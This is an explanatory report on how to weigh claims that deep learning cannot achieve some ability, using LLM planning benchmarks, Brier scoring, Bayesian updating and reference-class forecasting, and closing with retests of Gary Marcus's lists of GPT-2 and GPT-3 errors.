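# How to weigh a new claim that deep learning cannot do something

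## What exactly does a limit claim say, and what is it to be calibrated about one?

A limit claim is a statement that systems of some kind cannot achieve some ability, now, by a date, or ever. This report is about such claims for deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. The training method is almost always gradient descent, which adjusts the network's numerical weights in small steps to reduce its error. The best-known examples of deep learning are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Most LLMs use the transformer design, and developers usually train them further to follow instructions or to reason at length. Researchers have argued from the start about how far deep learning systems can go.

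In April 2026 Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, told an audience that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and that this was "complete BS". *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), Brown University's account of the talk, adds that his new company had recently raised over $1 billion for a different approach. The money at stake is some reason to ask exactly what the claim says, but no reason to dismiss it.

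### The parts of a claim

A usable limit claim specifies the system, the ability, the level of performance, the aids allowed and the time span. Slogans such as "Language models cannot plan" leave most of these unspecified. This one is a useful example because sceptics and their opponents have both tested it on problems whose solutions a computer can check. A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard toy example, the planner has to restack blocks into a given arrangement. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University began testing language models on such tasks in 2022. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs that write one token after another "cannot,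 by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

OpenAI then released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason before answering. It solved 97.8% of the group's 600 small Blocksworld problems, where the best earlier model had solved 62.6%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) kept the claim about LLMs and followed OpenAI in treating o1 as a new kind of model, a "Large Reasoning Model". A footnote in the earlier paper had already warned that training on step-by-step data changes the nature of the training, so this was not simply a retreat. Still, anyone who had taken "language models" to include the leading companies' next products would have wrongly expected o1-preview to do badly on these problems.

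Anyone making a limit claim therefore needs to specify whether it covers one model, all transformers, or anything that learns by gradient descent. Forecasts that deep learning will succeed can also define the system so loosely that they exclude almost nothing. For example, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on deep learning alone, objected to a forecast about any "deep learning based model" because the phrase might cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms.

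The word "planning" is no clearer. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) distinguishes giving correct answers, which a system might do from memory and pattern-finding, from "principled reasoning", and cares only about the latter. A test score measures correct answers, so using it as evidence about principled reasoning requires a further argument about how the system got them. Kambhampati's group supported such an argument by renaming the actions and objects in each problem, which makes remembered solutions harder to use. GPT-4's score fell sharply, while conventional planning programs still solved the problems.

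A limit claim may also treat several abilities as one. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models, each with at most 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 problems of eight kinds. A statistical model with two underlying abilities fitted the answers better than a model with one. Huang and colleagues call one of them operational reasoning, the ability to tell which actions the rules allow and what each would change. The other, structural enumeration, is working out whether a goal is reachable and what every route to it must pass through. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but did little for structural enumeration, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. For models of that size, "cannot plan" could therefore be roughly right about structural enumeration but wrong about operational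 reasoning.

The level of performance a claim refers to matters as much. o1-preview solved nearly all the small problems but only 23.6% of 110 larger ones, and it recognised only 27% of unsolvable problems as impossible. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 small problems in about a quarter of a second each. Whether o1-preview "can plan" depends on whether the standard is doing better than earlier models, matching Fast Downward, or never producing a false plan.

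Outside help can reverse the answer. The words "by themselves" in the 2024 claim exclude an arrangement that Kambhampati's group recommends, in which a language model proposes plans and a separate program checks them. That combination solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems.

Slogans obscure the time span of a limit claim more than any other part, because English sentences don't have to state one. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) notes that a result in the past tense refers to a particular sample, while the same result in the present tense conveys something broader. For example, "GPT-4 produced a working plan about 12% of the time" describes an experiment, but "Language models cannot plan" gives no date, so each reader has to assume one.

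### Three strengths of one sentence

Suppose the level is solving as many competition problems as the best conventional planners, with no outside tools. The slogan could then mean any of these:

- The present claim: no current language model does this.
- The dated claim: no language model will do it by the end of 2026.
- The never claim: no language model ever will without a different method.

Each claim needs its own probability. If all three cover the same systems, the never claim implies the dated claim, which implies the present claim, so a stronger claim can't be more probable than a weaker one. Someone in early 2024 might sensibly have given the present claim 95%, the dated claim 60% and the never claim 25%.

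The present and dated claims have since failed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition and checked every plan by program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, solved 245 tasks, and still solved 231 when all the names were scrambled. The best conventional planner solved 234, within limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini's lead was uneven, however. In the Rovers domain it solved 16 of 45 tasks, while the best planner solved 34. Gemini also used vastly more computing power. The test accepted any valid plan, and finding the shortest plan is a harder problem, on which Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage.

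The never claim is harder to refute, because the words "without a different method" subtly change which system it covers. In the interview that LeCun and Manyika (2026) published as *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that a "pure LLM" cannot plan by searching for a good output, and that systems in which a second network picks among many candidate answers are "no longer pure LLMs". A model that writes out one long chain of reasoning, with no second network choosing, falls somewhere between those descriptions. Narrowing the system in this way means that a never claim can still stand after the present claim that once seemed to follow from it has been refuted.

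Evidence for the present claim is often used to support the never claim. Kambhampati and colleagues reported GPT-4's 12%, found similarly poor results for each newer model they tried, and used these results to support a conclusion about auto-regressive LLMs in general. They also argued from mechanism that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning, and any conclusion beyond the models they tested depends on that argument. They wrote "cannot" in the title and abstract but "unlikely" a page later. In his own essay, Kambhampati was more careful, concluding only that neither reading nor experiment had given him a "compelling reason" to think that LLMs plan. That conclusion concerns the evidence available in 2024, so later models do not make it false.

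Sometimes the evidence does not even support a claim about current systems. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, traced citations of a 2017 experiment in which distracting sentences fooled reading-comprehension systems. A 2020 paper cited the experiment as a finding about "current deep learning systems", although by 2019 newer models had roughly halved the error rate on the same material. Bowman also drew ten papers at random from those analysing pretrained language models at a 2021 conference, and none examined a model released after summer 2019.

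One success refutes a never claim, while no number of failures can prove it.

### Whose words?

Readers have to judge a claim's strength from the claimant's own text, because opponents tend to overstate it. In January 2020 Marcus listed simple questions that GPT-2 had got wrong and called the model "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander's *My Bet* quoted the passage and summarised it as saying that GPT-2 had failed a test, "proving that something more is necessary". After Alexander's second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus complained in June 2022 that Alexander had put the word "prove" in his mouth. Marcus wrote that he had never claimed to have proved anything, and that the failures were "evidence (not proof)" for taking alternatives seriously. In the online text of the second post, the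 sentence he objected to now says that GPT's failures "provide evidence" that purely statistical AI is a dead end.

The difference is large. A person who says that GPT-2 proved the need for something else has staked everything on a never claim, and GPT-3's correct answers to many of the same questions are a serious embarrassment. A person who says the failures are evidence has asserted something about probabilities. (Alexander's main objection survives the correction: a small model failed, a model about a hundred times larger failed less often, and that pattern is poor evidence for a ceiling.)

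Marcus then put a 90% probability on the field needing a paradigm shift, while Alexander put it at 60%. Marcus put 80% on needing to include symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of rules and variables, while Alexander put it at 34%. They still had to agree on what counts as a paradigm shift, but events could in principle provide evidence for one person's estimates over the other's.

### Degrees of belief and how to score them

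A limit claim is a single statement that is either true or false, so its probability is a degree of belief rather than a frequency. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly a person expects the claim to be true given what they know. A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the statements they give a probability of 80% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can be calibrated about one claim alone. Being calibrated about a limit claim means choosing its probability using habits that, over many claims, produce probabilities that match the outcomes.

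The usual score for such figures comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up what was by then a controversy of more than fifty years about how to judge weather forecasts. For yes-or-no questions the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time.

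Suppose a forecaster rates five limit claims on their chance of surviving to the end of the year:

| Claim | Stated probability of surviving | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | survived (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | survived (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | fell (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | survived (1) | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | fell (0) | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.74, so the score is 0.148. A rival who answers 60% for every claim is perfectly calibrated on this set, since three of the five claims survived, but scores 0.24 because the Brier score also rewards giving higher probabilities to the claims that survive than to those that fall. Another rival, who is certain that A to D will survive and that E will fall, is wrong only about C and scores 0.20. Five forecasts are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, but the score is calculated the same way for five hundred. On average,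 forecasters score best by stating the probability they really hold.

### Changing the figure

Bayes' rule says how far new evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, the probability for a statement divided by the probability against it, so that 75% becomes 3 to 1. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

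Suppose someone puts 50% (odds of 1 to 1) on the claim that no model will pass a test of some ability within two years, and then today's best model fails it. If the claim is true, that failure was certain. If it is false, some model will pass within two years, but quite possibly not this one; say the chance of this failure was 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so the odds become 1.25 to 1 and the probability rises to about 56%.

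The same failure is much stronger evidence for the present claim, that no current model has the ability. If that claim were false, the best current model would probably have passed, so we can set its chance of failure at 0.1. The ratio is then 10, which raises a probability of 50% to 91%. These inputs are invented, but the gap between the results has a general cause. A failure today is much less surprising if models will succeed only later than if one can already succeed. The claim that no model will ever have the ability would usually gain even less than the dated one. Further evidence multiplies the odds again, but each new ratio must be calculated given the earlier evidence, so ten failures by one model on near-identical questions do not justify multiplying by the full ratio ten times.

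The prior can come from either an inside view or an outside view, a distinction made by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is a forecast based on how the particular case works. In an example from LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, someone who can do 20% of a project each day expects to finish in five days. An outside view is based on how similar earlier cases turned out, so it depends on which cases count as similar. The same person remembers that all their earlier projects finished just before the deadline, so they look up the deadline for this one and expect to need thirty days.

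## Which earlier claims should a new one be compared with, and what if people disagree?

Kahneman learned about the outside view while working on a school textbook. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgement and decision making, and he assembled a team to write the curriculum. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that the team had been meeting every Friday for about a year when he asked each member to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. All the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated this team slightly below average. The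 team carried on and took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

Fox's own written guess had been as hopeful as the rest. He knew how the other teams had done, but until Kahneman asked, he had not connected that knowledge with his forecast. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's estimate of seven to ten years a fluke, and rightly refuses to count one hit as evidence for the method. He argues more modestly that the record of similar cases gives a "baseline prediction", the best guess for someone who knows only a case's category, which should then be adjusted for the details. For example, the baseline for the height of a woman from New York City is the average for women there. Someone who learns that her son is the starting centre of his school's basketball team should raise that guess.

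Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the procedure for public works, under the name reference-class forecasting:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class varied.
3. Place the new case in that distribution, and depart from the usual outcome only on evidence that this case differs from the others.

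The first practical use came in 2004, when consultants reviewed the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected the line to cost about £320 million, a base estimate of £255 million plus a 25% margin. The consultants compared it with completed rail projects, half of which had overrun their estimates by more than 40% and a fifth by more than 57%. On that record, the line had an even chance of staying within £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million. The consultants concluded, without having to predict any particular mishap, that the promoter was too optimistic.

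For a limit claim, the past cases are earlier limit claims, and the outcome is whether anyone refuted them within a given time. There is much less data on these than Flyvbjerg had on roads. His class contained 172 completed road projects, and he had statistical tests to show which kinds of project carried similar risks. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 cases as the usual minimum. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss outcomes that have no precedent.

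### One case, many classes

Fox had one obvious class to consult, but most forecasters have several. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), describes how people can classify the same event in various ways, and how its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers had usually treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of the problem, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. So a forecaster who treats the probability of a limit claim as a degree of belief still has to choose a class.

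Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, repeat a philosophers' example. A thousand people attend a rodeo, and only ten of them pay. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% for him as an attendee, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Nobody else there is both, so no narrower class can break the tie. (As it happens, the counts contain the answer. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of the payers must be both, and that can only be Alfred. Anyone who kept the three percentages and threw away the counts would have lost the fact that settles the matter.)

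People choose a reference class using some model of what causes the outcome, and they often don't state that model. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous Outside Views*, illustrates this with the question of how long Kim Jong Un will live. One possible class is North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Another is his family, in which his brother died at 46 and his grandfather at 82. A third is dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. A demographer will look at age and sex, and a political scientist will look at regimes. Likewise, anyone who picks a class for a claim about deep learning's limits has already taken a view on why such claims turn out to be right or wrong.

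### Classes for a limit claim

The easiest class to build is failures on single test items. Critics often support a limit claim with a list of questions that the current model gets wrong, as Marcus did with GPT-2. These failures are common, each question has a definite answer, and anyone can try it on the next model. The class suits a claim that models will keep failing the same item, but it suits a broader claim less well because a model can learn to answer every question on a published list and still lack the ability the critic had in mind.

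Most critics care about a missing kind of ability, such as planning, so the natural comparison is with other claims that a kind of ability is missing. Those claims resemble the new one in what they assert, whereas a list of wrong answers resembles it only in the evidence. However, there are fewer of them, and people dispute their outcomes. For example, "Language models cannot plan" has proved false of the models of early 2024 and their near successors, but it has not been refuted as a claim about pure LLMs for all time. A sceptic and an optimist would record that outcome differently, so they need a rule for scoring outcomes before they can count how many claims have failed.

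Claims that rest on a proof should form a separate class because no larger model can overturn a theorem. When such a claim fails even though the proof is valid, it is because the theorem covered an idealised system and the real one differs from it in some way that matters. Mixing these claims with claims based on GPT-2's wrong answers would give a failure rate that describes neither group. However, there are few claims that rest on a proof, and they concern very different tasks.

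Other claims are about physical or commercial deployment, such as the claim that robots will not do the laundry in ordinary homes by 2030, or that driverless taxis will not serve most cities. Hardware, prices, regulators and customers all affect the outcome, so a record of test scores is a poor guide. The projects Flyvbjerg studied are a better comparison. He found that rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport had not improved in 70 years. If robot developers are as optimistic as railway builders, their delays will support a claim that robots won't do something by 2030, but not a claim that they never will.

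The widest class includes impossibility claims from all of science. It has the longest record, and many of its outcomes are settled, which is rare for claims about recent models. It includes claims that have held, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine, and refuted ones, such as the impossibility of heavier-than-air flight. But people remember the embarrassing failures best, and whatever decided whether aircraft could fly has little to do with what a neural network can learn. This class is useful mainly when no closer one is available.

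A single claim can belong to several of these at once. The 2024 claim by Kambhampati and colleagues rested on GPT-4's failures on specific problems, concerned a kind of ability, and drew on an argument about how much computation a model can do per token. If they had added that no company would use an LLM to route its lorries, the claim would also have been about deployment.

### Reference-class tennis

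When each side cites the class of past cases that favours its own conclusion, the discussion tends to stall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, calls this reference-class tennis. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates it with forecasts about AI that improves itself. One LessWrong user had grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by that user's count had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the great accelerations of growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and projected that the next growth mode would double in size every week or two. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to pick precedents, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects more of the same will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards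 that it resembled their class, without having given any reason in advance to prefer that class.

People who disagree about a claimed limit of deep learning can each pick earlier cases that support their view. If the claim is that no model will run a laboratory unaided by 2029, an optimist thinks of the questions that GPT-2 got wrong and GPT-3 got right, while a sceptic thinks of promised technologies that came late or never. Both may be counting honestly, but not everyone does. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from figures that promoters deliberately distort to win funding, and he expects his method to achieve little where people don't want accuracy. A company raising money and a critic known for scepticism have reasons to prefer different sets of earlier cases.

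The main argument for using rough classes is that people forecast badly without any. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Researchers first asked another group about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and that group's expectations were 20% lower. These students were still overconfident, but their forecasts had improved without any new information. Flyvbjerg adds that the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them, because bias is greatest there.

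Hanson argues that new theories are very easy to invent and are best tested on familiar cases, where there is plenty of evidence. Forecasters dealing with unfamiliar cases should therefore rely on concepts that have already proved useful in familiar ones. He also warns that people can always explain why the present case is an exception, as they did during the dot-com boom. That warning applies equally to sceptics who say that this time the obstacle is fundamental and to optimists who say that this time the technology is different.

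Yudkowsky objects that the experiments behind the outside view tested it on almost identical cases. In one, people who had described in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Others, who were only asked for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which is also when they remembered finishing similar work. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar ones. This year's shopping differs from last year's no more than last year's did from the year before, and much the same causes affect it each time. Nobody has shown that the method works when a forecaster compares self-improving AI with the invention of farming.

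A rate can also depend on conditions that nobody has written down. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrows this point from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to lower unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. The refutation rate of limit claims may depend on conditions in the same way. Developers have trained successive models with far more computing power, and many critics have focused on whatever the latest model got wrong. If either practice changes, the rate may change too, and nobody could foresee that from a count of past claims. Yudkowsky proposes looking for a causal account that fits all the precedents, instead of treating unlike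 ones as competing samples from the same population.

Causal accounts have problems too, even in an example meant to support them. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, points out that computer chips had for decades become faster at carrying out one instruction after another. Extending the trend meant predicting further gains, while an argument from energy use and heat implied that the trend would end around 2005. It ended in 2004. However, a comment below the essay reports that a researcher found warnings in the industry's own forecasts that chips might stop getting faster between 2003 and 2005, but found nobody who had predicted that they would. The researcher also found that published speed targets remained much too high until 2007. So the right argument was available in advance, but few people seem to have turned it into a confident forecast.

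Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2010 essay that he had engaged with the details for years and that it was unfair to describe him as wanting to end the argument with a single projection. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually did not. Hanson also called the inside and outside views two ends of a continuum, on which the main question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Their remaining, narrower disagreement is about how far a forecaster can go from the recorded cases before the record stops being useful.

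Yudkowsky's barrel suggests testing whether the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other. Suppose a critic has published ten kinds of visual puzzle that successive models could not solve, and now publishes an eleventh. This is fairly close to the Christmas shopping example, and what happened to the first ten is good evidence about the eleventh. Now suppose the claim is that gradient descent can never produce a system that forms new scientific concepts, and someone answers that experts once called flying machines impossible. This comparison fails the test badly. It might justify some initial doubt about the claim, but a decent argument on either side should be able to change that doubt a lot.

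### What people mean by "outside view"

The term "outside view" has made these disputes harder to follow. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed what he had heard AI forecasters call an outside view. The list included counting similar cases, extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to surveys or markets, shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list for "inside view" was just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

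Kokotajlo objects that the evidence for the outside view supports counting cases, but people cite it to support hunches. Someone who says that forecasters are usually too optimistic, and therefore adds five years "on the outside view", has picked the five years by intuition. He recommended permanently dropping both "inside view" and "outside view" and naming the actual method, whether that is a reference class, a trend, deference or a guess. He reserved "analogy" for comparisons with few cases or weaker similarities, and the comparison with flying machines is one of these.

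A later review on LessWrong disagreed with Kokotajlo's advice to avoid the term "outside view". The reviewer wrote that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", which is no great reason to abandon those words, and that many of the uses on Kokotajlo's list seemed legitimate. Avoiding a word was supposed to help people work out what they mean by it, but the reviewer remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" mostly making conversations worse. The reviewer preferred the milder advice to pause before using the term and to ask other people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but stood by his original version because some people had reported that it helped them, and he suggested polling the community. Another reader kept using "outside view" and "inside view" for a broad contrast between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms, without implying that either was better.

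Nobody in this exchange had more than anecdotes about whether the ban helps. For limit claims, the strict and the mild advice lead to the same question. If someone says that, on the outside view, a claim will be proved wrong within a year, the listener should ask which earlier claims they have in mind and how many of those were proved wrong. A speaker who can answer has a reference class, whatever they call it. Changing the vocabulary won't stop people from choosing a convenient analogy and calling it a reference class.

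### What to do when the classes disagree

The simplest precaution is to fix the class before looking at its rate. Yudkowsky suspects that in hard cases people search for a class that supports what they already believe, and a written rule makes this harder. The rule should mention only features that someone could check without knowing how each claim turned out. For example, it might admit every claim a researcher published between 2019 and 2024 that language models lack a named ability, provided it comes with a test others can rerun. This would also include claims that still stand, which seldom make the news. The precaution is imperfect because anyone who follows the field remembers the famous failures and already has some idea of the rate. It works better if a sceptic and an optimist agree on the rule and someone else does the searching.

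The rule for choosing earlier claims can be only as narrow as the number of cases allows. If 15 of 25 claims turned out to be false, the rate is 60%, with a standard error from sampling of about 10 percentage points. If 3 of 5 did, the rate is the same but the standard error is about 22 points. A class of five close matches may be less informative than a class of 25 looser ones.

It is often better to use both. Kahneman has since advised choosing more than one class and thinking more if their rates disagree. Muehlhauser recommends weighting each class by its relevance, then adjusting the result for anything special about the case. In his example, someone chooses a restaurant in an unfamiliar city using online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual tastes. They then change the plan after eating a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. He also suggests saying "an outside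 view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

Steinhardt, in *Combining Forecasts*, shows how to choose the weights. The question, which he put to the staff of a forecasting course, was whether the autobiography *Will* would be among Amazon's three best-selling non-fiction books in a given week. It had been first the week before and seventh the week before that. Of the books in the top three in recent weeks, 5 out of 15 had stayed there the following week. Of those in first place, 1 out of 5 had stayed in the top three. Two still narrower classes gave 1 out of 4 and 1 out of 2. The closest match to *Will* thus had only two cases behind it. Steinhardt weighted each class by 1/v, where

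v = σ² + p(1 − p)/(N − 1)

Here p is the rate in the class and N is the number of cases. The first term, σ², is a judgement about how much the class as a whole might differ from the new claim, and it does not depend on N. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as N grows.

The weighted average was 34% after a correction for the book being in first place, since such a book should do better than a typical one in the top three. Steinhardt raised it to 36% because the classes partly repeated the same information. Then a colleague noticed that autobiographies often stay near the top for a while, and that this one had been unusually popular. The colleague put the chance well above 50%, and the book did stay in the top three. One success proves little, but Steinhardt sensibly concludes that looking for another way to approach the question is often a better use of time than refining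 the weights.

If two classes, each with 30 earlier claims, give estimates of 85% and 20%, sampling error cannot explain the gap, and adding more claims to each class won't close it. At least one class is a bad match for the new claim, and most of the uncertainty is about which one.

With enough cases, people can settle such a disagreement by testing. Roth and Tolbert imagine a hospital with two statistical models that predict which patients will need to return. For some patients, model A gives a chance of return at least five percentage points higher than model B does. Across that group, the models' average forecasts differ by at least five points, so at least one average must be 2.5 points or more away from the actual rate of return. The hospital can see which model is wrong, correct it, and repeat the test on the remaining disagreements. Each correction lowers a model's Brier score, which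 cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end, and by then the models seldom differ by much. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 patients would be enough to bring two reasonably good models within five points of each other in 95% of cases. They stress that the problem remains for a single prediction.

A small version of the test is possible, even though nobody has 34,000 limit claims. We can set aside some past claims that fit both classes, calculate each class's refutation rate without them, and then check which of them were refuted. If the rates are 85% and 20%, and two of three such claims were refuted, the probability of those three results is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.108 at the higher rate and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 at the lower. The likelihood ratio is about 3.4 in favour of the higher-rate class, which is useful evidence from only three cases. The evidence is weaker if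 all three claims concerned the same generation of models, because one new model can refute several claims at once.

When people disagree about which class of earlier claims a new one belongs to, it is usually most productive to argue about the feature that separates the classes. Many failures on single test items disappeared when developers trained larger models. People who think a missing ability is different usually think larger models will still lack it. It therefore helps to check whether larger models already fail less often at what the new claim describes. In Huang and colleagues' study of planning, for example, larger models were hardly better at working out what every route to a goal must pass through. A sceptic whose claim concerns that skill has a checkable reason for separating it from the failures that larger models overcame.

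Focusing on the feature also reduces the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson. The feature comes from an idea about causes, as Yudkowsky wants, and we can check past claims to see whether it has predicted anything, as Hanson wants. Manheim similarly writes, from his experience forecasting share prices in tournaments, that the exact choice of reference class matters much less once a forecaster has a sound model of how prices move.

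### Combining 85% and 20%

Sometimes a forecaster needs a probability before anyone has settled the argument. Suppose a critic claims that no language model will pass a certain test of long-range planning before the end of 2028. Suppose also that the record of single-item failures implies an 85% chance that someone will refute the claim in time, while the record of missing abilities implies a 20% chance.

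One way to combine the two is to average the probabilities. With equal weights this gives (0.85 + 0.20)/2 = 52.5%. The other way is to average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. The odds of refutation are 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 in one class and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 in the other, and their logarithms are 1.735 and −1.386. The average is 0.174, which corresponds to odds of 1.19, or a probability of 54.3%. A forecaster who thinks that the claim has more in common with the missing abilities might give that class three times the weight:

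| Weights (single items : missing abilities) | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 52.5% | 54.3% |
| 1 : 3 | 36.3% | 35.3% |

Reversing the unequal weights would give 69% and 72%. The choice of weights therefore changes the answer by more than 30 points, compared with at most three for the choice of averaging method. With equal weights, the two methods differ by at most about six points when both rates are between 10% and 90%.

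Outside that range the method matters a great deal. If the lower rate were 1%, as it might be for claims that rest on a proof, averaging probabilities would give 43% and averaging log-odds 19%. If no claim in a class had ever fallen, its raw rate would be zero, and the log-odds average would be zero too, whatever the other class showed. (Laplace's rule avoids this, because it never turns a finite record into a probability of exactly zero.)

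Averaging probabilities is correct if exactly one class is right and the weights are the chances of each being right. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both rates are imperfect estimates of the same underlying chance. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay reports that standard Bayesian model averaging tends to do worse in practice than cruder methods, and attributes this to its assumption that only one model is correct. That is some reason not to insist on averaging probabilities here, but with rates of 85% and 20% the two methods give similar results.

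Along with the 52.5%, the forecaster should publish both rates, the weights and the observation that would change them, because readers can't tell from that figure alone how far the forecast could move. Two classes with rates of 52% and 53% would produce the same figure, but learning which class fits better would then change almost nothing. Here it would move the forecast to 85% or to 20%. Even partial evidence has a large effect. Suppose that larger models would improve steadily on the test with probability 0.8 if the claim belongs with the single-item failures, and 0.2 if it belongs with the missing abilities. If they do improve, the weights change from 1 : 1 to 4 : 1, and the chance of refutation rises to 72%. If they don't, it falls to 33%.

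## How have earlier limit claims fared where they can be counted?

The rates of 85% and 20% in that example are imaginary, and real ones are hard to find. To measure one, someone has to record exactly what a model failed to do and then try the same thing on a later model. People have done this for a few lists of errors and for one set of prize-winning tasks. Forecasting tournaments provide another kind of evidence, about whether people expected too little or too much of AI.

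### The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

Marcus's January 2020 list was mostly unfinished sentences for GPT-2 to complete. The model gave five as the total of two trophies plus one, and English as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Hamburg. In 2022 Alexander gave nine of these prompts, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3. It got five clearly right and two clearly wrong, and the other two were debatable, so he put its score at between five and seven. In one of the debatable answers, the model gave Spanish as the fluent language of someone from Trenton, New Jersey. Alexander thought this a fair guess, since Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he reworded the prompt to be about a Trenton native's most likely first language, the model chose English.

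Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis had published a second set of errors, this time from GPT-3, in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020. In one, a lawyer with a stained suit goes to court in a bathing suit. Alexander retested six of these on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of six. He marked four answers right, gave half a mark for the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now had some excuses prepared, and gave nothing for a garbled conversation about buying a toy top. In 2023 a reader of the essay gave all fifteen prompts to GPT-4, after asking it for short answers, and judged every answer correct.

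Alexander saw a cycle in this. A company releases an impressive model, and a critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at a trivial task and concludes that the task needs real intelligence. A larger model of the same type then does the task, and the critics move on to a slightly harder one.

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had muddled Alexander's requests for stained-glass designs, and he guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the mistakes. A commenter, Vitor, replied that DALL-E made these mistakes because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be as hard as building general intelligence. They agreed on a three-year bet, and in 2025 Alexander announced that he had won.

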